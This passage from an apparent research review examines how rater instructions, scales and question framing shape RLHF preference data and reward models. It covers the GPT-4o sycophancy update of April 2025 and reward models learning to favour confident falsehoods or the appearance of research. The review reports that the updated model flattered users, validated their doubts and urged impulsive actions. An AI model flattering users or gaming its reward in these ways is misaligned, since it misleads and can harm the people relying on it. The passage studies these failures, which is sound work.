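The assertive answers contained about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, but raters marked less than a third as many. These raters had accuracy on their list and were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so they spent less than three minutes on a typical pair.

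The raters may have been a little more attentive than the table suggests. Four raters usually judged each answer, and the researchers used the most common verdict, so an error that only one rater found did not count. The researchers also expected a particular result when they did their own checking.

Raters also had trouble keeping the listed qualities apart. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters marked these answers as factually wrong more often, even though the facts in them were no less likely to be true and raters had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people quickly decide an answer is bad and then expect to find errors in it.

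The error-checking group also gave overall scores, which show how listing criteria first affects an overall judgment. Nearly all the listed errors correlated more closely with this group's scores than with the scores of people who had no list. The researchers call this a priming effect. However, some of the increase in correlation would probably occur anyway, because the same people marked the errors and gave the scores.

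The list hardly changed the average scores, but it may have changed which model won. Without the list, Falcon 40B came first with 3.79, ahead of MPT 30B with 3.76. With it, MPT led by 3.77 to 3.66. Falcon had made more errors of relevance and formatting, which raters with a list would be more likely to notice. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

### Scores and choices

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, kept the criteria the same and changed how raters recorded their verdicts. All raters had to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own judgment. They scored single answers from 1 to 7 in one format, and in the other they chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The researchers then turned the scores into preferences, so that an answer scored 5 beat one scored 4.

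They report that the two formats disagreed in about 60 percent of cases, both for people and for GPT-3.5. Most of these disagreements were milder than the figure suggests. The results for the 500 pairs that people judged were:

| Scores compared with choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a preference in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

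People therefore reversed their preference in about one pair in seven, though the change of format may explain little of this. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well people agreed with each other on choices alone, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 percent agreement. By the same rule, scores and choices agree 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the first figure compares one rater with the majority of three others, but it suggests that changing the format caused about as much disagreement as changing the rater.

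The rating format may still influence which qualities people notice. In one example, raters who compared two answers chose the denser one and found the other dull, while raters who scored the answers separately penalised the dense one heavily. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which density helps an answer's score, so the example is a weak basis for a general rule.

The researchers also trained a reward model on each format, using GPT-3.5's labels because they had too few human ones, and used each model to pick the best of 64 answers. People then judged the selected answers against those of a reference model. When they chose directly between answers, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 points, compared with 5.3 for the one trained on scores. When they scored answers individually, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively, which is practically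 a tie. A company could therefore reach different conclusions about which training method works better depending on whether its evaluators choose between answers or score them.

The length of the rating scale can affect how closely people and language models agree. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), people scored the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with about a week or more between rounds and otherwise identical instructions. Their scores agreed most closely with the models' scores on the 0 to 5 scale. This does not mean that scores on that scale are more accurate, because a coarse scale can hide small disagreements.

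### Noticing a feature and enforcing a rule

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) changed the question they asked raters. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each banned three features. The meal policy, for example, banned high sugar content.

One group of people looked at photographs or comments and recorded which of several features were present, without knowing about any rule. Another group read a rule and decided whether each item broke it. Any one of the features was enough to break the rule, so in theory both groups should have found the same number of violations. For each rule, twenty people in each group judged each of 2,000 items.

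The people who only recorded features found more violations. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Verdicts differed significantly between the two questions on 37.8 percent of the meals but only 3.5 percent of the comments. The effect was therefore weakest for text, which is what most raters of language models judge.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested some other explanations. Telling the first group what setting the items were for did not remove the difference. Changing the order of the questions had no significant effect, and neither did asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of whether it violated the rule. They suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt them. For example, a dog's owner might lose their home if the dog is judged a violation, whereas calling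 the dog "large" only describes it.

Sparrow's raters looked for violations, while OpenAI's grader checked for features such as an apology. If people judge chatbots the way they judge dog owners, a company could get stricter safety labels by asking about features instead of violations, even if its rules stayed the same.

The team also trained classifiers on each set of labels. Those trained on feature labels found too many violations when tested against people's verdicts on the rules. This reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40 percent noise to the training labels. The classifiers trained on rule verdicts had an advantage because the test used the same kind of label, and none of the classifiers supplied rewards to a language model. But the experiment does show that the wording of the question given to raters can affect the model trained on their answers.

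### Examples that people copy

In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied the instructions for 14 datasets that test language understanding and found that the worked examples in instructions can narrow what people produce. The workers wrote questions rather than comparing answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about preference data.

On average, 72.7 percent of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one pattern of words, and 60.5 percent of the collected questions had the same pattern. In one task about the duration of events, all three examples and 87.6 percent of the test set questions used the words "how long".

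"How long" is a natural way to ask about duration, so the researchers tested whether the examples mattered by asking ten people to write questions with and without them. The phrase appeared in 38 percent of the questions written without examples and 68 percent of those written with them. In another task, the share of questions beginning "What is the name" rose from 8 to 32 percent. The test was very small, but the change was large in both tasks.

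The finding applies most directly when raters write their own prompts, as Anthropic's raters did. If the examples in the instructions are all about cooking and travel, raters may write too few prompts about grief or medicine, and the reward model will have little data on answers to such prompts. Raters who only compare answers cannot copy the examples in this way, but the examples might lead them to look for the faults shown and overlook others. Parmar and colleagues did not test that.

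### Asking the same person twice

People sometimes change their minds when they repeat the same comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about users, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 cases. Verdicts of "slightly better" were so unstable that the researchers tested their models only on "much better" ones. Nvidia had kept both kinds but gave the weaker verdicts a third of the weight.

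Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same instability in two existing datasets. They took pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By that measure, 20 percent of pairs were inconsistent in PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers, and 36 percent were in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was.

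One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers think that people have no real preference about a greeting like this but give a number because the task requires one. They attribute 25 of 44 large score changes on identical text to this, and another 14 to raters forming a preference on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. These figures cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that most preference labels reflect no real preference.

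In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 percent of cases. A company that removed such raters to clean up its data would also adopt a stricter standard of harm without changing its instructions.

The stricter standard may not be better. Someone who scores nearly every dangerous request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while a thoughtful person who uses the middle of the scale can easily differ by 15 points. The filter may favour people who give extreme scores. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would improve a reward model.

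Their evidence on wording is also limited, because it comes from only seven pairs of prompts, three of which they judged equivalent. On those three pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. In the most extreme case, a rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

If these changes were random, averaging over many raters would remove most of them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that averaging fails if a shared condition, such as stressful work, shifts many raters' judgments in the same direction. They propose ways to look for such an effect but have not yet shown that it exists.

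### Recent experiments with different instructions

*RubricBench* (2026) reports an experiment in which two experienced evaluators judged the same 100 pairs of answers, once with rubrics written by people and once with rubrics written by Google's Gemini model. They chose the correct answer less often with Gemini's rubrics. When Gemini was the judge, the same change in rubrics lowered its accuracy from 83 to 54 percent, which is close to guessing. In one case from the benchmark, a generated rubric put literal obedience above safety, so an answer that broke the safety policy was accepted.

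This is good evidence that a rubric can change people's verdicts, even for the worse. If the evaluators had relied only on their own sense of quality, the poor rubrics would not have made their verdicts worse. But two people are a very small sample, and the benchmark's standard for a correct answer may already be closer to the human rubrics.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of changing only the question when people compared two routes in a simple driving game. One route might have collected more points so far, while the other showed better decisions about reaching the goal. The new questions moved people's choices towards the intended standard, but the effect was significant only for some standards in some settings. Training people beforehand worked better, but those who had to apply their training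 to a new game failed to follow one of the standards, perhaps because they were tired. The researchers report that such methods can improve the reward functions learned from people's choices, though comparing routes in a driving game is very different from judging an essay.

Other material on the screen, besides the instructions, can influence how raters label. In the experiment reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), some of the 410 participants saw labels suggested by a language model. They often adopted these suggestions, so their labels as a group became more like the model's. They felt more confident but did not work faster.

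None of these experiments had people label language model answers under different versions of the instructions and then trained a separate reward model on each set of labels. *AIR* (2025) comes close, since it compares several scoring methods and tests the models trained on the results, but its raters were language models. The full test with human raters would cost more because people would have to label thousands of answers at least twice.

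### Three ways to miss a named quality

Suppose raters are told to choose the more accurate of two answers to a user who asked how tall Napoleon was. Answer A states firmly that he was only 5 foot 2. Answer B says hesitantly that he was probably about 5 foot 6, and that the lower figure comes from old French units. B is right, but three raters choose A.

One rater doesn't know Napoleon's height and doesn't look it up. She sees no difference in accuracy and picks the shorter answer. Another takes "accurate" to mean faithful to the historical record, where the figure of 5 foot 2 does appear. The last rater assumes that someone who sounds so sure must be right. All three verdicts look the same in the data, but each rater has made a different mistake:

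- **The quality is not perceived.** Repeating the instruction in bold type won't help a rater who can't see the error. More time, a source on the screen or a rater who knows the subject might.
- **The quality is read differently.** A definition or a good example can correct this. Asking the rater again next week will not reveal it, because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly consistent.
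- **Another quality stands in for it.** Researchers can detect this by changing the suspected substitute and checking whether verdicts change when the named quality does not. Hosking and colleagues did something similar with tone, but they had to check the facts separately because the assertive answers also contained more errors.

These mistakes can have different effects on a reward model. If raters cannot perceive a quality and do not judge another in its place, their verdicts contain no information about it, and the reward model learns to ignore it. If raters interpret a word differently from one another, the reward model learns a mixture of their interpretations that perhaps none of them would endorse. Judging a substitute quality can do more damage, because the reward model may learn to score a confident falsehood above a hesitant truth.

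The mistakes often occur together, as they probably did when Anthropic's raters favoured answers with broken links. The features that Movva and colleagues found in preference datasets can show which qualities the preferred answers tend to have, but not which mistake the raters made.

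## How closely the instructions match the attribute list of the formal model

In the formal model of an incomplete list, a human chooses some attributes for the robot's objective, and the rest do not affect it. Rater instructions are less strict, because raters can reward an unlisted quality or overlook a listed one. The instructions therefore affect how much each attribute counts more than which attributes count.

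### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cap the length of the human's list. Rater instructions have no such limit, and Apple's ran to 170 pages.

Even a long list of principles leaves much to the rater, as *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl and colleagues, 2025) explains. For any pair of answers, the principles may all favour the same answer, conflict, or favour neither. The rater has to use discretion in the last two cases. Adding a principle can reduce the number of pairs that no principle decides, but it will probably create more conflicts. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) reports that Buyl and colleagues found that conflicting and undecided pairs make up a large part of the data used for alignment. Annotators disagreed even about pairs where all the principles favoured the same answer.

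The comparison fails where the formal model assumes that an unmentioned attribute has a weight of exactly zero. A rater who chooses between two whole answers can consider anything in them. Some instructions include a catch-all, such as Sparrow's general rule against harm or Apple's satisfaction rating. An unlisted quality can also gain weight because it often accompanies a listed one, as neat headings may accompany a complete answer. Raters' own tastes matter too, as with those who favoured an American suicide hotline because it fit their idea of a helpful answer.

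Surge AI explicitly excludes AI takeover claims from the safety label, which comes closer to the formal model because it amounts to setting one weight to zero.

The reward model can also fail to learn an attribute that the instructions list. The proxy in the formal model depends on the true value of each listed attribute, but a rater has to judge those attributes from the answer alone, in a few minutes. When Anthropic's raters rewarded broken links, the reward model could learn to score the appearance of research, which is not one of the attributes people care about. This failure can't occur in the formal model, where the robot can neglect an unlisted attribute such as well-being but can't fake a listed one such as revenue.

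The model also assumes that more of every attribute is better, but longer responses aren't always better, as Nvidia's changing treatment of verbosity shows. Instruction writers could ask for "the right length" instead, but raters would have to work out what that was for each prompt.

The theorems describe a robot that increases its proxy as far as possible, whereas language model training includes a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. Under the formula for the optimum given earlier, two answers with equal scores keep their original odds relative to each other, so a quality with zero weight declines only when it competes with something that earns a reward.

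Suppose a model is equally likely to write a kind answer or a curt one, and the curt one scores 0.5 higher because it is shorter. If the penalty strength τ is 0.5, training makes the curt answer e^1, or about 2.7, times as likely as the kind one. If τ is 0.1, the curt answer becomes e^5, or about 150, times as likely, and the model almost never writes the kind one. A weaker penalty thus brings training closer to the outcome in the theorems.

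### A small weight instead of none

The earlier example of a content recommendation system can show what a small weight does. The following numbers extend that illustration and do not come from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper. Utility, the resource limit and the starting state of (3, 3, 6, 6) stay the same, but the two omitted attributes now have a weight of e in the proxy:

proxy = revenue + engagement quality + e × (diversity + well-being)

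The proxy reaches its maximum when each attribute is proportional to its weight. Utility at that point is 10√2 × (1 + e) / √(1 + e²).

| Weight e | Final revenue, engagement quality, diversity, well-being | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70 | 15.5 |
| 0.3 | 6.77, 6.77, 2.03, 2.03 | 17.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.32, 6.32, 3.16, 3.16 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.0 |

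When e is above about 0.35, final utility exceeds its starting value of 18, so optimisation leaves the human better off even though the proxy still undervalues half of what they care about. Neither theorem applies when e is above zero, because the proxy then depends on all four attributes.

The example does not show how large e is in any real reward model. The threshold also depends on the starting point. If the system had started at (5, 5, 5, 5), any weight below 1 would have caused a loss.

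A small positive weight on an attribute doesn't guarantee that the robot will keep any of it, because the outcome also depends on the constraint. The model's constraint limits the sum of the attributes' squares, so the first few units of an attribute use up very little of the limit, and the robot keeps some of every attribute that has a positive weight. Suppose instead that the four attributes themselves may total at most 20, and utility is the sum of their square roots. Each unit that the robot moves from diversity to revenue then changes the proxy by 1 − e. Even with e at 0.9, every such move raises the proxy, so the robot continues until diversity and well-being are both zero. Utility is then at most 6.3, compared with 8.9 for an equal split.

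The example also keeps e constant, while a real reward model may weigh qualities differently in answers unlike those that raters compared.

Developers would need to measure the weights to know which qualities are at risk. Wang and Huang propose a "distortion index" that uses the known structure of a reward model to predict before release which qualities will get too much or too little effort and how severe the distortion will be. But the index covers only the qualities that someone has thought to include.

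### Shared norms as unwritten terms

Incomplete lists are normal in human agreements, and people usually manage with them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a worker paid for each box carried across a room. The contract does not mention vases. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, but a robot with the same terms as its reward function knocks it over.

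The worker's contract includes implied terms as well as written ones. Someone who breaks the vase may lose the job, get a bad reputation, have to pay for the vase or simply feel ashamed. The implied terms depend on the circumstances. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured people, nobody cares about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing down all of a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conclude that an AI system would need to be able to work out what people would consider wrong in a new situation.

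Several of their reasons why contracts are incomplete also apply to rater instructions. People fail to foresee a case, as when OpenAI did not specify how often a safe request should come with a bad refusal. Some terms are too expensive to enforce, and Google told its raters that they did not need to check facts rigorously. Other terms depend on what nobody can observe, such as a model's beliefs. Contract writers may also deliberately leave a decision to someone who will know more later, much as OpenAI told raters to use their best judgment.

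Raters are in the same position as the worker with the boxes. If one of two answers about planning a funeral contains a pun about the deceased, most raters will choose the other, although none of the published criteria mentions puns. The raters apply an unwritten norm, and the reward model can learn from their choices. Incomplete instructions are therefore less dangerous than an incomplete proxy, as long as raters share the relevant norms and feel free to apply them.

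Raters do not always have that freedom. The worker avoids the vase partly because other people would punish the damage. A rater is more likely to get into trouble for working slowly or disagreeing with a reviewer. Surge AI warned raters who often marked answers unsafe that they might be overthinking the rules. A sensible rater might respond by ignoring problems that the rules do not cover.

Norms also vary between places and change over time. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade et al., 2025) points out that even a rule against "harmful bias" is incomplete, because the meaning of both words depends on context. In its example, a chatbot suggests an evening in a bar to someone who lives where alcohol is illegal. A rater in another country may see nothing wrong with the suggestion. Old labels can also preserve old norms, such as the view that working from home is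 unprofessional.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also distinguish a community's norms from an individual's preferences. Norms develop from a group's behaviour, so asking people what they like may not reveal those norms. For example, an LMArena voter who asks for an abusive joke may vote for the model that supplies one because they prefer it, even though they know other people would object.

Economic research on contracts also suggests that adding terms can do harm. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Holmström and Milgrom found that a fixed salary can therefore be better. A new criterion that is easy to check could similarly draw raters' attention away from qualities that the instructions leave to their judgment. The priming effect that Hosking and colleagues reported is consistent with this.

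### What reaches the reward model

Raters can use shared norms to fill gaps in the instructions, but a reward model learns only from differences that were present in the answers and that raters noticed. For example, if no vase appears in the training data, the raters' respect for vases doesn't affect what the model learns.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe this problem in their work on 40 million preference pairs. In some pairs, the user had asked a vague question and both answers requested clarification, differing only in phrasing. They criticise current preference data for recording which answer was preferred but not how the two differed. In early experiments, they found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach reward models irrelevant cues such as text format. They describe these experiments as understudied, so the result is only a warning.

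How much an error affects the fitted score depends on how many raters notice it. Suppose every rater rejects a false answer if they notice the error and otherwise chooses at random. If 90 percent notice, the true answer wins 95 times in 100, because half of the remaining 10 percent also choose it. The fitted gap in score is then ln(95/5), or about 2.9. If only 20 percent notice, the true answer wins 60 times in 100 and the gap is about 0.4. The more obvious error affects the score about seven times as much, even though the raters care about truth equally in both cases.

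This is a serious objection to relying on raters' common sense. Shared norms can lead raters to give an unlisted attribute some weight, but not much if the attribute is hard to see.

Liu and colleagues tried to make the relevant differences clearer. For each pair in the first stage of their project, a language model described the qualities a user would want and wrote a guideline for choosing between the answers. Human annotators rated a random sample of 500, giving the lists of qualities an average of 4.52 out of 5 and the guidelines 4.03. In the most carefully checked part of the data, people corrected the descriptions, made the final choice, and discarded pairs when they could not decide.

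A guideline for a single pair can cover a quality that general instructions would never include, but it can also direct the rater to the wrong difference between the answers. The reward models learned only from the chosen and rejected answers, so the written reasons could affect the models only by changing which pairs the researchers used and how they labelled those pairs.

### Revising the instructions

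A company that revises its instructions resembles the human in the formal model who gives the robot a new proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular revisions can keep raising utility until the most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. This result requires, as in Theorem 3, that the robot waste no resources and that the proxy contain the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. The human must also see the state of the world before each revision and be able to switch the robot off, and the robot must change the world only slightly between revisions.

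If the robot can waste resources, the human's safest choice is to switch it off at once, because it might otherwise destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue.

Companies meet some of these conditions better than others. They can stop training and inspect a model's answers, which is how Anthropic found that its models kept recommending therapy, but seeing how a model affects people over several years is much harder. Choosing the attributes that matter most now is similar to writing instructions around a model's current faults, as some of Scale AI's clients did. The formal model supports this approach for a short time, even if the list leaves out something important that the language model already does well. The company must then notice when that quality starts to decline.

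Revised instructions also differ from a new proxy because old comparisons can stay in the data. Suppose a company has 10,000 pairs in which the answers differ only in kindness, and the kinder answer won half the time. It adds kindness to the instructions and collects 1,000 more pairs, in which the kinder answer wins 80 percent of the time. Training on the new pairs alone would give a reward gap of about 1.4. In the combined data, the kinder answer wins 5,800 of 11,000 comparisons, and the gap is only 0.11. The company can discard or relabel the old pairs, but that costs money. OpenAI's rule-based rewards come closer to the formal model, since researchers could refit the weights in a few minutes.

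Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that revising the proxy can lead to the best possible state if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant. Each new proxy then needs to include only the most and least sensitive attributes. In the numerical example, the human could first pair revenue with diversity, which raises utility from 18 to 19.5. Pairing engagement quality with well-being then raises it to 19.97, and two more revisions raise it to the maximum of 20.

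By the same logic, a company could revise its instructions to address the quality its model most neglects and the one it most overdoes, perhaps accuracy and length. But this would work only if the language model kept everything else unchanged while it learned. The penalty on moving away from the starting model doesn't guarantee that, because it only discourages change in general.

### Who fills the gaps

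Stańczak and colleagues warn against taking the contract comparison too literally. If alignment is just a contract to complete, the designers remain in charge and their task is to write better terms. They think it matters more who helps decide what a model should optimise for.

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters could have in producing preference data. They can extend the designers' judgment, which is the role that OpenAI's screening favoured. They can provide evidence about facts or about a community's views. Or they can have some authority of their own, as a randomly chosen or representative group whose decisions the designers have agreed to accept.

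Suppose a seven-year-old asks a chatbot whether Santa Claus is real, and a rater must choose between a plain no and a suggestion to ask a parent. The attribute list includes truthfulness but not leaving certain subjects to parents. A rater whose role is to extend the designers' judgment tries to guess what the company would want, and the company can overrule a wrong guess. A rater whose role is to supply evidence might report what most parents would prefer, and the company should not dismiss that report just because it disagrees. Raters with authority settle the question themselves.

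Coyne classifies Anthropic's early data and Sparrow, but not InstructGPT, as evidence. Authority appears mostly in research proposals such as "jury learning", in which a developer chooses whose judgments count and in what proportions. By Coyne's standard, LMArena's voters would have only a weak claim to authority because they are self-selected and do not represent the public.

Real projects often mix the roles. For instance, Anthropic's Slack discussions of hard cases could replace its raters' own views with the company's. When unclear instructions leave each rater to choose a role, Coyne calls the result "fragmentation". In the Santa example, one rater might follow company policy while another votes as a parent. Coyne suggests fragmentation may partly explain why raters agree so little, although no experiment has separated it from other causes.

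Coyne proposes collecting judgments of different qualities separately. Designers could decide the tone of an answer, and a representative group could decide whether a model should take sides on political controversies. For offensiveness, a company would need evidence of a community's standards. Coyne would also treat the dose of a medicine as a question of evidence, because designers know no more about it than raters do. That works only if the raters are experts, and Google's contractors, who had three minutes for a task, had no advantage over the designers.

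Separate judgments still have to be combined into one reward. Coyne leaves open how to weight them, but points out that any single reward already contains a weighting. Anthropic and Meta set their weightings outside their rater instructions.

### From closed lists to open judgments

The table below orders the main cases from the most closed list to the most open judgment. Some positions are debatable, especially where a company combines the two. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, for example, add a closed list for safety to an open judgment of helpfulness. The table includes the commercial guidelines because of how they limit a rater's judgment, whether or not a company used the results for training.

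| Case | What determines the score or verdict | How an unlisted quality can count | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Points for criteria that physicians wrote | It cannot, unless it helps to meet a criterion | Closed |
| HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 | Weighted sum of ratings | Through the helpfulness rating, which covers overall quality | Mostly closed |
| Surge AI's safety guidance | Detailed rules for marking answers safe or unsafe | Through a rater's doubts about how a rule applies | Mostly closed |
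| OpenAI's rule-based rewards | Weighted propositions plus a helpfulness score | Through the helpfulness score | Mixed |
| Sparrow | Rule violations plus choices between replies | Through the general rule against harm and the choices | Mixed |
| Apple's guidelines | Six ratings, then a comparison | Through the satisfaction rating, within limits that the software sets | Mixed |
| Llama 2 | Separate choices for helpfulness and safety, then a fixed threshold | Through either choice | Mixed |
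| InstructGPT | Rankings based on three defined qualities | Through the overall ranking and the rater's best judgment | Mostly open |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, human labels | A choice with a guideline for each pair | Through the guideline or the final choice | Mostly open |
| Anthropic's early data | Choices of the more helpful or more harmful answer | Through each rater's understanding of those words | Mostly open |
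| AlpacaFarm | A choice based on a few suggested qualities | Through personal preference, which the guideline allows | Mostly open |
| LMArena | A vote without criteria | Through anything the voter notices and cares about | Open |

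## Qualities that the instructions leave unspecified

Raters can judge unlisted qualities, but they notice some much more easily than others. They are less likely to object to undeserved praise than to a pun in an answer about a funeral, and nobody can tell from a single answer whether a user will come to rely on a chatbot too much. The documents differ in how they treat six qualities that raters could easily miss:

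- flattery, which many sources call sycophancy, meaning praise or agreement that the user's work or opinion does not deserve
- stated confidence that matches accuracy
- the user's long-term interest
- dependence on the system
- effects on people outside the conversation
- consistency over long exchanges

### Four kinds of gap

The published instructions for InstructGPT, Anthropic's early assistant and Sparrow do not mention flattery or dependence by name, and neither do the definitions of HelpSteer2's ratings, though a few rules come close. Anthropic's raters were supposed to mark down an answer in which the model claimed to have a son who was good with pets, and one that prolonged a practical conversation with needless questions.

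*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) gives the full list of Sparrow's rules, which includes "Do not build a relationship to the user". The researchers based this rule on work about people relying too much on human-like systems, but the rule mentions only a relationship. A student who has a chatbot do all their homework depends on it without having a relationship with it, so a rater would have no violation to record.

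Nvidia used a language model to look for flattery in the reasons that raters gave for their choices. It found sycophantic factors, which Wang and colleagues describe as similarity to the prompt, in only 1.4 percent of the explanations. But few people would write that they chose an answer because it agreed with them. Most of the prompts also came from other people's conversations with ChatGPT, so an answer that flattered the user did not flatter the rater. Anthropic's raters and LMArena's voters wrote their own prompts, so they had more reason to enjoy the flattery.

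Instructions mention other qualities in a word or phrase but barely explain them. Sparrow's rule on microaggressions describes them as statements that "in subtle ways communicate some sort of bias" against historically marginalised groups. Raters who judged the same conversations often disagreed about how this rule applied, and Glaese and colleagues suggest that better instructions or training might help.

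Even when rater instructions define a word, the dataset may define it differently. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) had raters compare answers to HelpSteer2 prompts using a "preference vector" of (0.7071, 0.7071), which weights helpfulness and verbosity equally. Its instructions defined verbosity as how appropriate the length was, but on HelpSteer2's own scale, a high verbosity score means a long or wordy answer. If the models' targets followed that scale, the raters were judging a different quality from the one the models were trying to match.

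Developers add some criteria to their instructions only after a model has failed to meet them. DeepMind wrote Sparrow's helpfulness rules, such as staying on topic and not repeating itself, after seeing its first dialogue model fail in those ways. That model rarely produced harmful language unless someone provoked it, so the researchers based most of the harm rules on published research and then looked for cases where the model would break them. If they had waited for failures, they might have missed those rules. Developers seem to have added criteria about judgmental refusals, evasive answers and preachiness only after people disliked them in earlier models.

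Designers also rule out some qualities on purpose. Glaese and colleagues left out social, linguistic and environmental justice because they thought these goals needed other methods. They also replaced the aim "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly.

The HelpSteer2 guidelines published by Wang and colleagues required raters to skip any question about the assistant's own identity or characteristics, so raters could not penalise a chatbot that answered such a question by claiming to be human. Sparrow's rules banned that claim, and Anthropic encouraged its raters to test for it. Surge AI also deliberately excluded AI takeover claims from its safety label. Because the instructions disclose these exclusions, outsiders can at least dispute them.

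### Documents and qualities compared

A quality missing from an excerpt or a leak may still appear in the full instructions. For example, the InstructGPT excerpt omits the instruction to reward epistemic humility, and outsiders know about that instruction only because the researchers mentioned it elsewhere.

The table uses four entries:

- **Named:** the text mentions the quality or its opposite.
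- **Implied:** a rule about something else would catch some clear cases.
- **Absent:** a complete list or set of definitions contains neither, apart from a general ban on harm.
- **Not known:** the public text is incomplete and does not settle the question.

| Document | Flattery | Matching confidence | Long-term interest | Dependence | People outside | Long exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
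| InstructGPT, excerpt | Implied | Implied | Implied | Not known | Named | Not known |
| Anthropic's helpfulness task, excerpts and messages | Implied | Named | Implied | Implied | Implied | Not known |
| Sparrow, complete rules | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named | Implied |
| HelpSteer2, short definitions of the ratings | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| Apple's guidelines, press summary | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Implied | Not known |
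| Surge AI's safety guidance, quoted passages | Not known | Not known | Implied | Not known | Implied | Not known |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, public accounts | Named | Named | Implied | Implied | Named | Not known |

The table includes the Model Spec, though it is not a set of rater instructions, because it mentions flattery and none of the rater instructions are known to.

Several of the "implied" entries are weak. Under the instructions for InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and HelpSteer2, a good answer corrects a false premise. A rater could therefore penalise a model for agreeing that Hillary Clinton went to prison, but not for calling a dull poem brilliant. Sparrow's ban on claiming feelings rules out "I love your poem", though perhaps not "Your poem is wonderful". Long-term interest is implied mainly by rules that forbid bad advice or favour seeing a professional.

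Anthropic gave raters the most detailed instructions on confidence. It asked for "appropriately humble" answers, warned about overconfidence and wanted more humility on important or sensitive questions. HelpSteer2 also had raters report confidence, but this was their confidence in their own correctness rating, not how confident the answer sounded.

HelpSteer2 asked raters to judge the last answer in the context of the conversation and gave them a checkbox for contradictions. But the prompts averaged only 2.8 turns, and a separate model had written the assistant's earlier replies, some of which were already contradictory. So raters had little chance to see whether a model would keep to its own advice over a conversation of fifty turns.

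### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The Model Spec discouraged flattery, but an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made the model flatter users more. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. Late on 27 April, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the flattery. The next day, it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

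OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, called this account "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one that followed. That second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

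OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, follow the Model Spec and please users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

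In an invented example, a user wants to spend their savings on opening a café, and the model could give a frank answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the frank answer at 2.0 and the flattering one at 1.4. User ratings add 0.25 to the frank answer and 0.75 to the flattering one. Another change adds 0.2 to the flattering answer alone.

| Signals used | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
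|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| Main signal and user ratings | 2.25 | 2.15 |
| Main signal and the other change | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| All of them | 2.25 | 2.35 |

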